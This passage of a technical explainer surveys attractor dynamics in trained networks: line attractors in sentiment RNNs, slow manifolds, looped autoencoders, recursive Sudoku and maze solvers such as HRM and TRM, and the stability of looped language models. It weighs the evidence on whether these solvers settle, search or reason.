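The accuracy figures support this. A simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the best network. On IMDB film reviews it reached 88.5%, slightly more than any of the recurrent networks.

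The linearised model reproduced the network less well than the geometry suggests. When it was reset to the network's true state at every token, its error in predicting the next state was about 10%. Without these resets, its errors accumulated, and it classified reviews much worse than the LSTM did. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear rule can do most of the task, and the poor result comes from errors in the approximation. The line attractor still explains what the network stores and roughly how each word changes it.

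Counting words doesn't explain how a network handles "not bad". A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line of slow points with one eigenvalue near 1. It also had faster-decaying directions associated with the two modifiers, so it could hold a temporary change of context without storing it in the total. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), earlier work on text classification found that N classes give a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, so two classes give a line and three give a triangle.

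### Why exact lines break and slow ones survive

All these lines consist of slow points, which is almost unavoidable in a trained network. In the two-unit line attractor, dx₁/dt = dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁ − x₂, each unit inhibits the other with strength exactly 1. If the strength is 1.01, the difference between their activities grows at a rate of 0.01, and one unit eventually suppresses the other. If it is 0.99, the difference shrinks at the same rate until the two are equal. The difference persists only if the strength is exactly 1, and training is unlikely to produce exactly that value.

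The drift is slow, though. After 10 units of time, a stored difference of 0.4 grows to about 0.44 in the first case and shrinks to about 0.36 in the second. The network still corrects an error in the sum about 200 times faster than the memory drifts.

Ságodi and colleagues use Fenichel's theorem to explain the slow manifold, or "ghost", that remains when a continuous attractor breaks. The theorem applies if nearby states return to the original attractor at no less than some fixed positive rate everywhere along it, and if the change to the dynamics is small enough. The ghost then has the same shape as the original and lies close to it, and states drift along it at a speed proportional to the size of the change. The average memory error after time t is at most t times the highest drift speed. Conversely, if the highest speed on a slow manifold is η, a change to the dynamics no larger than η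 can turn it into an exact continuous attractor.

The long-run behaviour is much less predictable. Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a six-neuron model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading. The noise broke the model's ring of fixed points into 2 to 12 isolated ones. On a perturbed ring, stable points and saddles may alternate, and a remembered angle then drifts to a nearby stable point. Otherwise, the state circulates slowly in a limit cycle, and the memory eventually disappears.

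Sussillo and Barak had seen something similar in a network of 100 units that averaged the last two pulses it received. The network stored the two values on a surface of slow points that contained only two true fixed points, so a search for exact fixed points alone would have missed almost all of its memory. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the surface stayed in roughly the same place and the network's state drifted faster, but the average squared error remained below 0.01.

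### Does the task determine the dynamics?

If every network that learned a task had the same fixed points, analysing one network would show how the task has to be solved. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether this was so with 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine waves and the two noisy streams. The networks differed in architecture, activation function (the function each unit applies to its summed input), size, training settings and random starting weights.

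They first compared the shapes formed by the networks' states, allowing for stretching and rotation. These shapes depended heavily on architecture and activation function. On the two-stream task, some trained networks were more similar to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different activation function. Comparing shapes this way can therefore be an unreliable test of whether two networks do the same thing.

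The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, the researchers represented each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures. But the comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the networks whose number differed from the most common one. These were less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have used a different solution. In the task with two streams, the arrangement of the fixed points still depended on the activation function, and networks with gates had many more eigenvalues near 1 than simple networks.

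In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-unit networks to start at (1, 0) and be at (0, 1) at time 10. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, and others had a limit cycle that passed close to it. In a third group, the state passed through the target at the right moment and then decayed to zero. The third group gave the right answer without an attractor at the target, so a correct answer is not evidence that a network has settled into an attractor.

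Larger networks also varied. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on each of three tasks inspired by neuroscience. In one task, the network had to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first pulse as a slow point and others as a limit cycle, and both kinds did well within the training range. With stronger pulses and longer delays, the output of one network that used cycles began to oscillate. In another task, the network had to measure the interval between two pulses and then wait equally long before responding. When the interval was longer than any in training, one network responded before the second pulse arrived.

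Turner and colleagues call their results "superficially opposite" to the earlier ones, and suggest that the choice of tasks and the use of unfamiliar inputs explain the difference. This seems right, because a task constrains a network's dynamics only where training tests them. A network that must hold any of eight combinations for an unpredictable time almost has to keep eight states nearly still. If the network only has to be in the right state at one moment, its state can change in any way afterwards. Looped transformers can also reach equal accuracy with different dynamics.

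Later measurements fit this explanation. Ságodi and colleagues trained several kinds of network to remember an angle or track a heading. Every trained network contained a slow manifold that matched the circle of possible angles, although the researchers described its shape in detail only for a representative set. Most had a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, whose number varied between networks, while a few had slow cycles on a torus. Networks that performed equally well for the 256 steps used in training could differ greatly over longer periods. In the long run, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

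A network's architecture can narrow the range of solutions it learns. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studies networks that divide each unit's activity by a measure of the activity around it. On a task of remembering a target position, these networks consistently learned a nearly continuous attractor, whatever their size and random starting weights. The highest drift speed was about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The paper describes this as an "extremely flat energy landscape", but it measured speed, and slow drift does not require an energy function.

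### Running an autoencoder in a loop

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed description. An encoder E turns an input, such as an image, into a code z, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the input. A decoder D turns the code back into an image. In normal use each part runs once, so the network has no trajectory.

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, create one by decoding a code, encoding the result and repeating:

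z(t+1) = E(D(z(t)))

If the autoencoder copied everything perfectly, every code would be a fixed point. Real autoencoders make errors, and ordinary training tends to make the combined map contract, bringing nearby codes closer together. Short codes, training on noisy images and penalties on large weights all have this effect. Fumero and colleagues found that iterating this map often leads to attractors.

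They also prove that, under certain assumptions, each step moves a code towards regions where the codes of real data are denser. The proof assumes that the map contracts throughout a convex region containing all its fixed points, and such a map can have only one fixed point. The models in the experiments had many attractors, so the theorem can apply to at most one basin at a time, and only the experiments support any wider connection with the data. The iteration also generally doesn't follow an energy function unless the Jacobian of the map is symmetric.

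Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on three collections of small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. When the codes were short, the attractors decoded to images that closely resembled training examples, and the models copied new images poorly. With longer codes, the resemblance weakened and the copies improved. Similarly, a model trained on handwritten digits had a single attractor at the start of training and gained more as its copies of new images improved.

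The attractors of large pretrained models are harder to interpret. Fumero and colleagues ran the loop from 4,096 random codes on the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attractors decoded to textures and geometric patterns without recognisable content, but combinations of a few of them reproduced real images from six datasets better than combinations of random codes did. This suggests that the attractors contain some information about images. However, random codes are a weak baseline, and the experiment did not test whether codes taken after a single pass would have done as well. Some of the end points may also be slow points, because the program stopped each run once the steps became small enough or after 500 iterations.

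The most useful result concerns detecting images unlike those a model was trained on. For an autoencoder trained on the ImageNet collection, Fumero and colleagues measured how far a new image's trajectory stayed from the attractors of training images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this method wrongly accepted 26–30% of images from four other datasets. Comparing the images' codes directly with those of training images wrongly accepted between 35% and 100%. A stronger alternative, which accounted for the spread of the training codes, came within about one percentage point of the trajectory method on one dataset but did much worse on the other three.

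An autoencoder's attractors appear when an analyst repeatedly feeds the network's output back into it. They can show which codes the learned map pulls together and whether it has memorised particular examples, but the model does not reach these states when it processes an image, because it has already produced its copy before the loop begins. The three-bit memory network, by contrast, moves to a stable state each time it stores a bit, so its attractors are part of how it performs the task.

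The same limit applies to a preliminary test on two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2. Fumero and colleagues fed the output of each model's last layer back into its first layer for 300 rounds. The changes between rounds got smaller and the states stayed bounded, but neither model feeds its last layer's output back in this way when it writes text.

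## Puzzle solvers that settle on an answer

Some small looped models solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Unlike autoencoders, they loop in normal use, so any attractors they have are part of how they reach the answer. This makes them the strongest evidence for the claim that a network reasons by moving through a landscape.

A Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid with some digits given. The solver must fill in the rest so that every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Most of the experiments use Sudoku-Extreme, a collection with 1,000 very hard puzzles for training and 422,786 for testing. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and an answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells are right.

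### How the solvers update their state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced the design that other researchers abbreviate to HRM. Its state has two parts, z_L and z_H, and a small transformer updates each of them. If x is the encoded puzzle, the first transformer computes

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

twice, and the other then computes

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

once. The model goes through this cycle twice, and an output layer converts z_H into a digit for every cell. All of this makes up one *segment*. The next segment continues from the state that the last one left, and the model runs up to 16 segments. If each segment counts as one time step, the update map has the familiar form z(t+1) = F(z(t), x).

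During training, a loss function compares the decoded answer with the correct one after every segment, a technique called *deep supervision*. This trains the model to improve whatever state it receives. With 27 million parameters, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), interpreting z_H as the current answer in encoded form and z_L as working notes. TRM uses a single two-layer network to update both. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and repeats this cycle three times per segment. With 5 million parameters, it solved 87.4% of the puzzles.

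Jolicoeur-Martineau also cites an independent analysis of HRM by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. On this benchmark, deep supervision over several segments raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-part recursion inside each segment raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. The larger gain from deep supervision is a good reason to treat the segment as the unit of time.

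### The fixed point that HRM's training assumes

Computing a gradient through every update of a long run takes a great deal of memory. Wang and colleagues therefore computed it only through the last update of each part of the state. They justified this *one-step gradient* by assuming that the state has by then reached a fixed point z\* = F(z\*, x). A small change in the weights θ moves such a point by

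dz\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

Here J is the Jacobian at z\* and I is the identity matrix. The term ∂F/∂θ is the effect of the weights in a single step, and the inverse matrix adds their effect through all the earlier steps. The one-step gradient leaves out the inverse matrix.

The shortcut is harmless in the one-unit tanh network. The slope at the attractor 0.957 is about 0.17, so the one-step gradient is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.17), or about 1.2. If the slope were 0.99, the factor would be 100. With many units, the gradient can also point in the wrong direction. The shortcut works only when the state has stopped changing and the Jacobian there is small.

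Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM's state has reached a fixed point, because the model makes only four updates before the two that the gradient covers. Wang and colleagues supported the fixed-point assumption with an example in which the residuals fell over time, but the example used longer cycles than their experiments, and the residual of z_H still stayed well above zero. TRM avoids the problem by computing the gradient through a full cycle of seven updates, which requires no fixed point. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put the one-step gradient back into TRM, its accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 56.5%. So a solver can learn the task without this assumption, and whether its state settles has to be measured.

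### Nearly solved puzzles and long plateaus

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, made such measurements on HRM. On the hard test puzzles, the model kept a correct answer once it had found one. On much easier puzzles, made by blanking one row or one cell of a complete grid, it remained stable only about 75% of the time. In some runs it found the solution in the first segments and then overwrote it. In others it was wrong throughout, even with a single empty cell, because nothing in the architecture forces it to copy the given digits.

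Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to its training. The model had seen only very hard puzzles, and because no gradient connects the segments, each segment learned to solve a hard puzzle in one go. It therefore had little practice in leaving an almost finished grid alone. After they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the correct answer became a stable state for easy puzzles. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

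They also tracked the error from segment to segment. On individual puzzles, it dropped quickly to a moderate level, stayed there for many segments, and then either fell to zero within very few segments or never did. Averaged over all test puzzles, the error fell smoothly because these jumps came at different times. If 16 puzzles were each solved at a different segment, their average error would fall in a straight line even though none of them improved gradually.

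Ren and Liu sort the trajectories into four kinds. In a "trivial success", the model finds the solution within the first few segments. In a "non-trivial success", the state stays near some point for many segments, then jumps straight to the solution. In a "trivial failure", the state wanders or oscillates while the error remains high. In a "non-trivial failure", the state converges to a spurious attractor, a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer. Ren and Liu identified these patterns by eye from two-dimensional projections, which can give a misleading picture of the trajectories.

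### Rival attractors

A stronger test is to choose where the state starts. Ren and Liu did this with a puzzle that HRM had solved only after its state stayed at a false answer for a long time. They started the model from many points on a plane containing both the false answer and the correct solution. From points closer to the solution, the model solved the puzzle in one or two segments. From points closer to the false answer, the state went there first and stayed for a long and varying time, sometimes permanently. A clear boundary separated the two sets of starting points.

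This intervention shows that both places attract nearby states. Strictly, though, a state in the basin of a stable fixed point never leaves that basin. HRM adds no noise as it runs, so if its state stays near one place for ten segments and then jumps away, it was not in the basin of a stable fixed point there. It may have been near a saddle, or near a slow point like the "ghosts" that remain after an attractor disappears. Only runs whose state never leaves are candidates for true spurious attractors, and 16 segments is a short time to identify them.

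Ren and Liu suggest that a wrong answer can attract the state because the network behaves as if it were reducing the number of rule violations in its grid. They define a conflict count E, which adds one for each repetition of a digit in a row, column or box. If one cell of a correct grid changes from 4 to 5, its row, column and box each contain two 5s, and E is 3. E doesn't depend on the solution, which the model can't access when it runs. On the plane in Ren and Liu's example, the false attractor lies in a shallow dip of E. On the straight line from there to the true solution, E first rises slightly and then falls to 0.

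They warn that it would be "premature" to say HRM optimises this quantity. Their map shows where the count is low around one pair of attractors, but not that it falls from each segment to the next, as an energy function would have to. The count also leaves out the given digits, so a correct solution to a different puzzle also scores 0. But anyone can compute the count without knowing where the trajectories go, which is one condition for a useful landscape.

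If false attractors cause failures, a different start or a slightly different map should rescue some runs. Adding noise directly to HRM's state mostly made the model unstable, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the model instead. They renamed the digits, such as by swapping all the 1s and 2s, which keeps the puzzle's logic the same. They also ran ten versions of the model saved at different points in one training run. In each case they took a majority vote among the runs in which the model's halting signal had fired. Nine renamed copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, the saved versions raised it to 64.2%, and the two together raised it to 85.4%. Combining both with the easier training puzzles raised accuracy to 96.9%.

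On mazes, where the model must find the shortest route through a 30 × 30 grid, the same methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. But HRM nearly always solved a maze in the first few segments or not at all. Most of its failures came from instability at the end of the run, and false attractors were rare.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the comparison from selected examples to 200 Sudoku puzzles. Solved and failed trajectories occupied different regions and moved differently, which makes it less likely that Ren and Liu picked unusual cases. However, the trajectories' positions would differ even without attractors, because the states encode different answers.

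### Stuck or unfinished?

TRM appeared to fail in a similar way. The workshop paper *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (Efstathiou and Balwani, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into recurring features, to follow TRM's states on Sudoku-Extreme. The model formed a hypothesis early, after which the features repeated almost periodically and mainly stabilised the answer. Trajectories separated within the first steps and went to different local minima depending on where they started. Failed runs levelled off at what the paper calls "stable high-loss attractors". Adding noise to the initial answer and making repeated attempts brought the unmodified TRM close to the best accuracy then known.

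*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports similar basins for several types of puzzle and adds noise to the state at every step instead of only at the start. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) describes the ordinary TRM as following a single path with no way to escape a bad region.

That description now looks too strong. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 steps instead of 16. The share of solved puzzles rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in a version that uses attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% in a version that mixes information between cells by a fixed learned rule. More than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs, which reached a solution without added noise or a new start. In the attention model, the median late solution came at step 62.

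The states of these unfinished runs were still changing at step 16. In the median run that later succeeded, z_L was changing by 76% of its own length per step, against 2.5% for puzzles that the model had already solved. This movement did not show in the error curve, which stayed flat because the decoded answer was wrong throughout. Runs that were still unsolved at step 512 were also changing substantially, so they had not settled at a false fixed point. They might still be in another kind of attractor, such as a cycle or a chaotic set that decodes to wrong answers, and 512 steps are not enough to rule that out. The results also concern TRM, not HRM. Still, they suggest that much of what looks like trapping after 16 steps is slow or wandering motion.

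Of the 875 puzzles that the attention model solved at some point, 859 stayed solved, and the other 16 reverted for a while but were solved again by the end. For 99.3% of the late solutions, z_H moved further in the solving step than in any earlier step, and the motion then dropped sharply.

A solved state is an attractor only if states displaced slightly from it return to it. Krishna and colleagues computed the Jacobian along the trajectories. At solved states in the attention model, a small displacement in the state's direction of motion shrank to about 0.25 to 0.31 of its size in one step, which mostly reflects the fact that the steps were getting shorter. But a displacement in the fastest-growing direction became about 27 times larger.

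A fixed point can be stable even if some displacements from it grow greatly in one step. Suppose a displacement (x, y) becomes (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) at every step. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the fixed point is stable. But a displacement of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step and isn't shorter than its original length until the eighth step. Krishna and colleagues didn't test whether this mechanism operates in TRM, but the attention model behaved similarly when they pushed its solved states in the fastest-growing direction. The displacement first grew about 28-fold, then shrank to 0.11 of its original size after 16 steps. In the other model, it was still 1.91 times its original size after 16 steps, so it is unclear whether that model's solved states attract all nearby states.

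### Training for better basins

Another approach is to try to train a network whose correct answers are easier to reach, instead of rescuing runs afterwards. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) keeps TRM's architecture but changes how it is trained. The paper uses the term "attractor landscape" loosely, to mean the collection of stable long-run outcomes of the update map for a puzzle. These outcomes can be fixed points or small sets of states among which the network keeps moving.

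They distinguish four types of landscape, which they illustrate with runs from 512 random starts on each of 256 Sudoku puzzles:

- No attractor decodes to the correct answer, so neither more steps nor more starts will help.
- Correct and spurious attractors exist side by side. More starts help, because some of them will fall in the right basin.
- There is a correct attractor, but its basin is small or attracts only weakly. More starts help to find it, and more steps help the state to settle.
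- The correct attractor has a large basin and is stable. More steps then improve the answer reliably.

The outcomes of runs determine which type a puzzle belongs to, so the type cannot also explain those outcomes. It does suggest what to change in training, though, and that gives the account a real test. Huang and colleagues made two changes. They started each training run from a random state instead of a fixed one, so that the network would learn to reach the answer from many places. They also shortened each step slightly and added noise:

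z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.95 (F(z(t), x) − z(t)) + 0.01 ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise should stop the network from relying on narrow paths and should move some runs out of bad regions.

If these changes enlarge the correct basins, the result should depend less on where a run starts. Huang and colleagues compared the accuracy on each puzzle from one start with the average over 128 starts. For Sudoku, the average difference between the two fell from 3.58 percentage points to 0.13, and for mazes from 28.60 to 1.33. Accuracy improved as well:

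| Method | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16 steps | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts in training | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise in training | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same model, 64 steps | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same model, 64 steps and 128 restarts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Most of the gain on mazes came from training, while most of the gain on Sudoku came from more computation. Training added less than two points on Sudoku, though that gain recurred across five repetitions with different random seeds. With extra steps, the baseline could also reach about 93% on a sample of 2,048 Sudoku puzzles, but it needed 3.76 times as many steps as the new model. Better basins therefore made the extra computation more efficient but weren't necessary for it to work, which agrees with what Krishna and colleagues found in ordinary TRMs.

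A high step limit also adds less computation than it appears to, because most puzzles don't need the extra steps. With a limit of 1,024 steps and no early stopping, the new model solved 96.1% of the sample. When a learned signal ended each run, the model solved 95.3% and used 58.7 steps on average.

### Convergence and correctness

Restarting the solver 128 times produces 128 answers and requires a rule for choosing one. One rule is to take a majority vote. Another is to pick the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps, on the assumption that the most settled run is the most likely to be right.

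Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which this assumption holds. Suppose that F shrinks all distances in a basin by at least a factor L < 1, and that the basin contains a fixed point z\*. If a state z has residual r, its distance from z\* is at most r plus the distance from F(z) to z\*, which is at most L times the distance from z to z\*. Rearranging gives

|z − z\*| ≤ r / (1 − L)

If L is 0.9 and the residual is 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point z\*. If z\* decodes to the correct answer by a clear margin, so does every state close enough to it. A small residual therefore guarantees a correct answer only if the nearby fixed point is correct, because the same inequality also holds near a spurious attractor, which decodes to a wrong answer.

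The shrinking condition is also hard to meet. In Krishna and colleagues' TRMs, every state they examined had at least one expanding direction, including the solved states. The inequality therefore doesn't apply to those models in this form, although it might under a different measure of distance.

In TRM without the new training, choosing the best-converged run, the one with the lowest residual, can do worse than a majority vote. Suppose six of ten runs reach the correct answer with a residual of 0.02, while four settle on one wrong answer with a residual of 0.01. The vote picks the correct answer, but the lowest residual belongs to a wrong one. If instead only three runs settle on the correct answer, while four unsettled runs decode to the same wrong grid, choosing by convergence gives the right answer and the vote does not. Huang and colleagues found that after their training, choosing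 by convergence was at least about as accurate as the vote for the same number of restarts. They call convergence "a learned proxy" and say its reliability depends on the landscape.

Runs from different starts can all agree on a wrong answer. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a maze solver with a setting that controls how strongly the input influences the state. At 0.7, runs from eight different starts converged to a correct solution. At 0.9, all eight went straight to a single point that did not solve the maze. Neither a vote among the runs nor a convergence test would have detected the error.

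Other signals can also select good runs. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports solving 97% of Sudoku-Extreme by taking the answer of whichever model in a group halts first, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* reached 98.75% by using TRM's halting signal to choose among noisy runs. TRM's halting signal is trained directly to predict whether the answer is correct. The residual isn't, which makes its success after Huang and colleagues' changes more interesting but doesn't make it a more reliable signal.

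### Guessing, searching or reasoning

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons, which they define as "approaching the solution gradually". Their two main arguments are that most segments make no visible progress and that repeated attempts help a great deal, whereas someone who deliberates carefully should gain little from more attempts.

Neither argument is conclusive. A person who solves a Sudoku by elimination may rule out candidates for a long time without writing down a digit, then fill in several cells at once. The decoded error would stay flat during that time too. Many conventional programs for logic puzzles also benefit from repeated attempts, and restart their search when it goes badly. Gradual improvement isn't sufficient for reasoning either, since water running downhill gradually approaches its lowest point without reasoning.

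Krishna and colleagues offer a hint, from another TRM, about whether the network makes hidden progress during the plateaus. They let a conventional backtracking program choose from the network's highest-ranked digits for each blank cell. Allowing up to three candidates per cell made hardly any more puzzles solvable, but allowing four raised the share by 22.3 percentage points. So in many failed runs, the network had ranked the right digit among its top four for every blank. That is far better than chance, but the program still had to do a lot of searching, and the result doesn't show that the ranking had been improving.

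Ren and Liu's other results are better evidence for their view. The rules of Sudoku don't depend on what the symbols are called, so a solver that followed them would do equally well after the symbols were renamed. HRM often did not, even though its training had included such transformations. It also failed on puzzles with one empty cell, where the answer is the only symbol missing from the row. Training on easier examples fixed that failure, so it isn't inherent in the architecture, but the original model had evidently learned something narrower than the rules.

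"Guessing" is also misleading because a random guess has practically no chance of filling a Sudoku grid correctly. In one attempt, HRM takes most of the constraints into account, and it works on puzzles that were not in its training set. Looping seems to be essential to this generalisation. The evidence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, which is more informative about generalisation than the shape of any trajectory. They trained a network with 42 separate blocks of layers, which learned 93.8% of the training puzzles but solved only 2.6% of the test puzzles. A network that applied two blocks 21 times each, using the same amount of computation, solved 32.6% of the test puzzles.

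The researchers on the other side call the process a search, but the dispute is partly about words. Efstathiou and Balwani describe it as "adaptive search through an attractor landscape rather than incremental refinement", so they agree with Ren and Liu that the answer doesn't improve step by step. Huang and colleagues also call it adaptive search, but they think a run refines its answer once it is in the right basin.

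A search, in the usual sense, proposes candidates, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. When an outside program restarts the model 128 times and selects one answer, the whole system clearly searches, and the 99.8% accuracy belongs to that system. It is less clear whether a single run searches. Huang and colleagues decoded one TRM trajectory and found what they call "erase then retry" behaviour, in which a cell alternated between 2 and 6, with one 3 along the way, before the grid became consistent. This looks like trial and error, but one trajectory can't show that a conflict caused the revision. Researchers could test this by changing the state so that it encodes a conflict in one row, then checking whether the network revises that row more than the others.

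The puzzles that are hard for the models also differ from those that are hard for a conventional search program. The difficulty ratings in Sudoku-Extreme measure how much backtracking such a program needs. Huang and colleagues' model solved some puzzles with extreme ratings and failed on easier ones, and the puzzles that Krishna and colleagues' attention model never solved had a slightly lower median rating than the rest. If these networks search, they search differently from the program.

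In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues propose a third reading, which treats the model's possible trajectories as samples from a probability distribution and an ordinary run as the special case with one sample and no noise. This explains why sampling several runs helps, but "inference" here means statistical estimation, so the explanation does not establish whether any run draws a conclusion from the clues.

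A Sudoku solution follows logically from its clues, and the best of these systems find it for almost every new puzzle, so in that sense they reach valid conclusions. The attractor account explains why a correct answer tends to persist, and why running the network for more steps and from more starting points helps. It does not explain how the clues lead to a particular digit, and without knowing that, we cannot tell a deduction from a very good learned shortcut.

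### Tasks with more than one right answer

Sudoku is unusually well suited to solvers that settle on an answer. The answer has a fixed size, so every state decodes to a complete candidate grid, and each puzzle has only one correct grid. Deep supervision also trains the model to output that grid after every segment. This directly rewards staying at the solution after reaching it, which partly explains why correct states are stable.

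*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) notes that most mazes in the standard collection, Maze-Hard, have several shortest routes, but the training data mark only one as correct, so training penalises the model for finding the others. Huang and colleagues found that on this collection, extra steps left accuracy flat or made it slightly worse, and random starts and noise became counterproductive. They therefore built a new set in which every maze has a single shortest route, and all the maze results in their table come from it. Having several valid routes also makes accuracy on the standard collection hard to interpret. Krishna and colleagues found that many of TRM's supposed errors there were valid alternative paths.

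The long plateau followed by a sudden solution also seems characteristic of hard Sudoku. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) compares HRM and TRM on three tasks. In mazes, the important changes came early. In Sudoku, they were spread over more steps, and the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles had no single sharp transition. The training method may transfer to other puzzles better than the pattern does. On Mini-ARC, a smaller set of puzzles like the Foundation's, Huang and colleagues' model solved 55.3%, against 48.4% for TRM and 44.9% for HRM.

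The answer to each of these puzzles is a small grid that a program can check. Language models are usually asked questions that have many acceptable answers, and even a mathematical theorem can have several valid proofs. If the maze results apply to such questions, training a looped model to settle on one reference answer would penalise it for reaching the other acceptable ones.

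## Looped models that oscillate, drift or settle slowly

TRM's state mostly settles once it has found a Sudoku solution, but the states of looped language models often keep moving. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained one such model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) reports that Geiping and colleagues found Huginn's states can follow orbits in several dimensions or drift along a roughly straight path, particularly at tokens that need more computation.

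Park and Rusch also cite Blayney and colleagues for cycles, in which the state follows the same closed path through the loop's layers on every pass. This is compatible with Blayney and colleagues' finding that most tokens converge to a fixed point. If the loop has four layers and the state goes through a, b, c and d on every pass, recording it after each layer shows a cycle, while recording it only at the end of each pass always gives d, a fixed point.

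A looped model can lose accuracy when its state drifts. Yang and colleagues trained single-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers in four passes, then ran them for more passes. The outcome depended on where the layer applied *normalisation*, which rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. In *pre-norm* models, which normalise only the input to each operation, the state grew with every pass and accuracy eventually collapsed. In *post-norm* models, which normalise the state after each update, the state stayed bounded and approached an attractor. That attractor often gave wrong answers, which fits poorly with the paper's description of a settled state as completed reasoning.

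Ouro, a pretrained looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters, also became less accurate with more passes. It averaged 67.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with four passes and 55.1% with eight.

### Shrinking, flipping and spiralling

The eigenvalues λ of the Jacobian J at a fixed point z\* determine whether displacements shrink and how the state moves near that point. A positive λ keeps the state on the same side of the fixed point, a negative λ makes it flip from side to side, and a complex pair makes it spiral.

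| Eigenvalue | Motion | Residual, as a multiple of the distance to z\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Approaches from one side | 0.10 |
| Size 0.9, angle 20° | Spirals in, with a full turn every 18 steps | 0.34 |
| −0.9 | Flips sides at every step | 1.90 |

All three displacements take 66 steps to shrink to a thousandth of their size, but their residuals differ because the residual is |λ − 1| times the distance from the fixed point. If a program stops the loop when the residual reaches 0.01, the slowly creeping state in the first case is still 0.1 away from the fixed point, while the flipping state in the last is only about 0.005 away. The residual therefore makes a creeping state look closer to the fixed point than it is and a flipping state look farther away.

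If |λ| is above 1, the displacement grows until the linear approximation fails, and what happens next depends on the rest of the map. In the network x(t+1) = −tanh(2x(t)), the slope at 0 is −2, so the swings around 0 grow until the state reaches the network's two-state cycle.

### Training and damping a loop so that it settles

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent such growth by adding to the training loss a penalty on the largest absolute eigenvalue. They also varied the number of passes at random during training. Their addition model then had 100% accuracy at every number of passes they tested. Ouro's average accuracy still fell with this method, from 74.2% at four passes to 65.6% at eight, but it fell more after ordinary fine-tuning, from 70.5% to 53.0%.

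Computing the eigenvalues of a large Jacobian takes too much computation during training, so the penalty uses a rough estimate. The program multiplies a random vector by J, rescales it to length 1, multiplies it by J again and takes the length of the result. For the map that turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y), this estimate is about 1.0 if the random vector is (0, 1), although both eigenvalues are 0.5. The penalty may therefore suppress temporary growth as well as instability. It also applies at whatever state the model has reached, which may not be a fixed point.

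Another option is to change the step while the model runs. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built FPRM, a puzzle solver that loops until its residual is small rather than for a set number of passes. On each pass, it multiplies the old state by learned factors and adds the encoded puzzle again. If these factors are small enough, the update map shrinks the distance between any two states, so the state must converge. But training can change the factors, and the state oscillated on some inputs.

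FPRM deals with this by *damping*, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value:

z(t+1) = ηF(z(t), x) + (1 − η)z(t)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1. Damping leaves the fixed points where they are but changes each eigenvalue from λ to 1 − η + ηλ. With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −1.1 becomes −0.05, so an oscillation that grew now dies out quickly. An eigenvalue of 1.1 becomes 1.05, so the fixed point is still unstable. In general, a small enough η makes a fixed point stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

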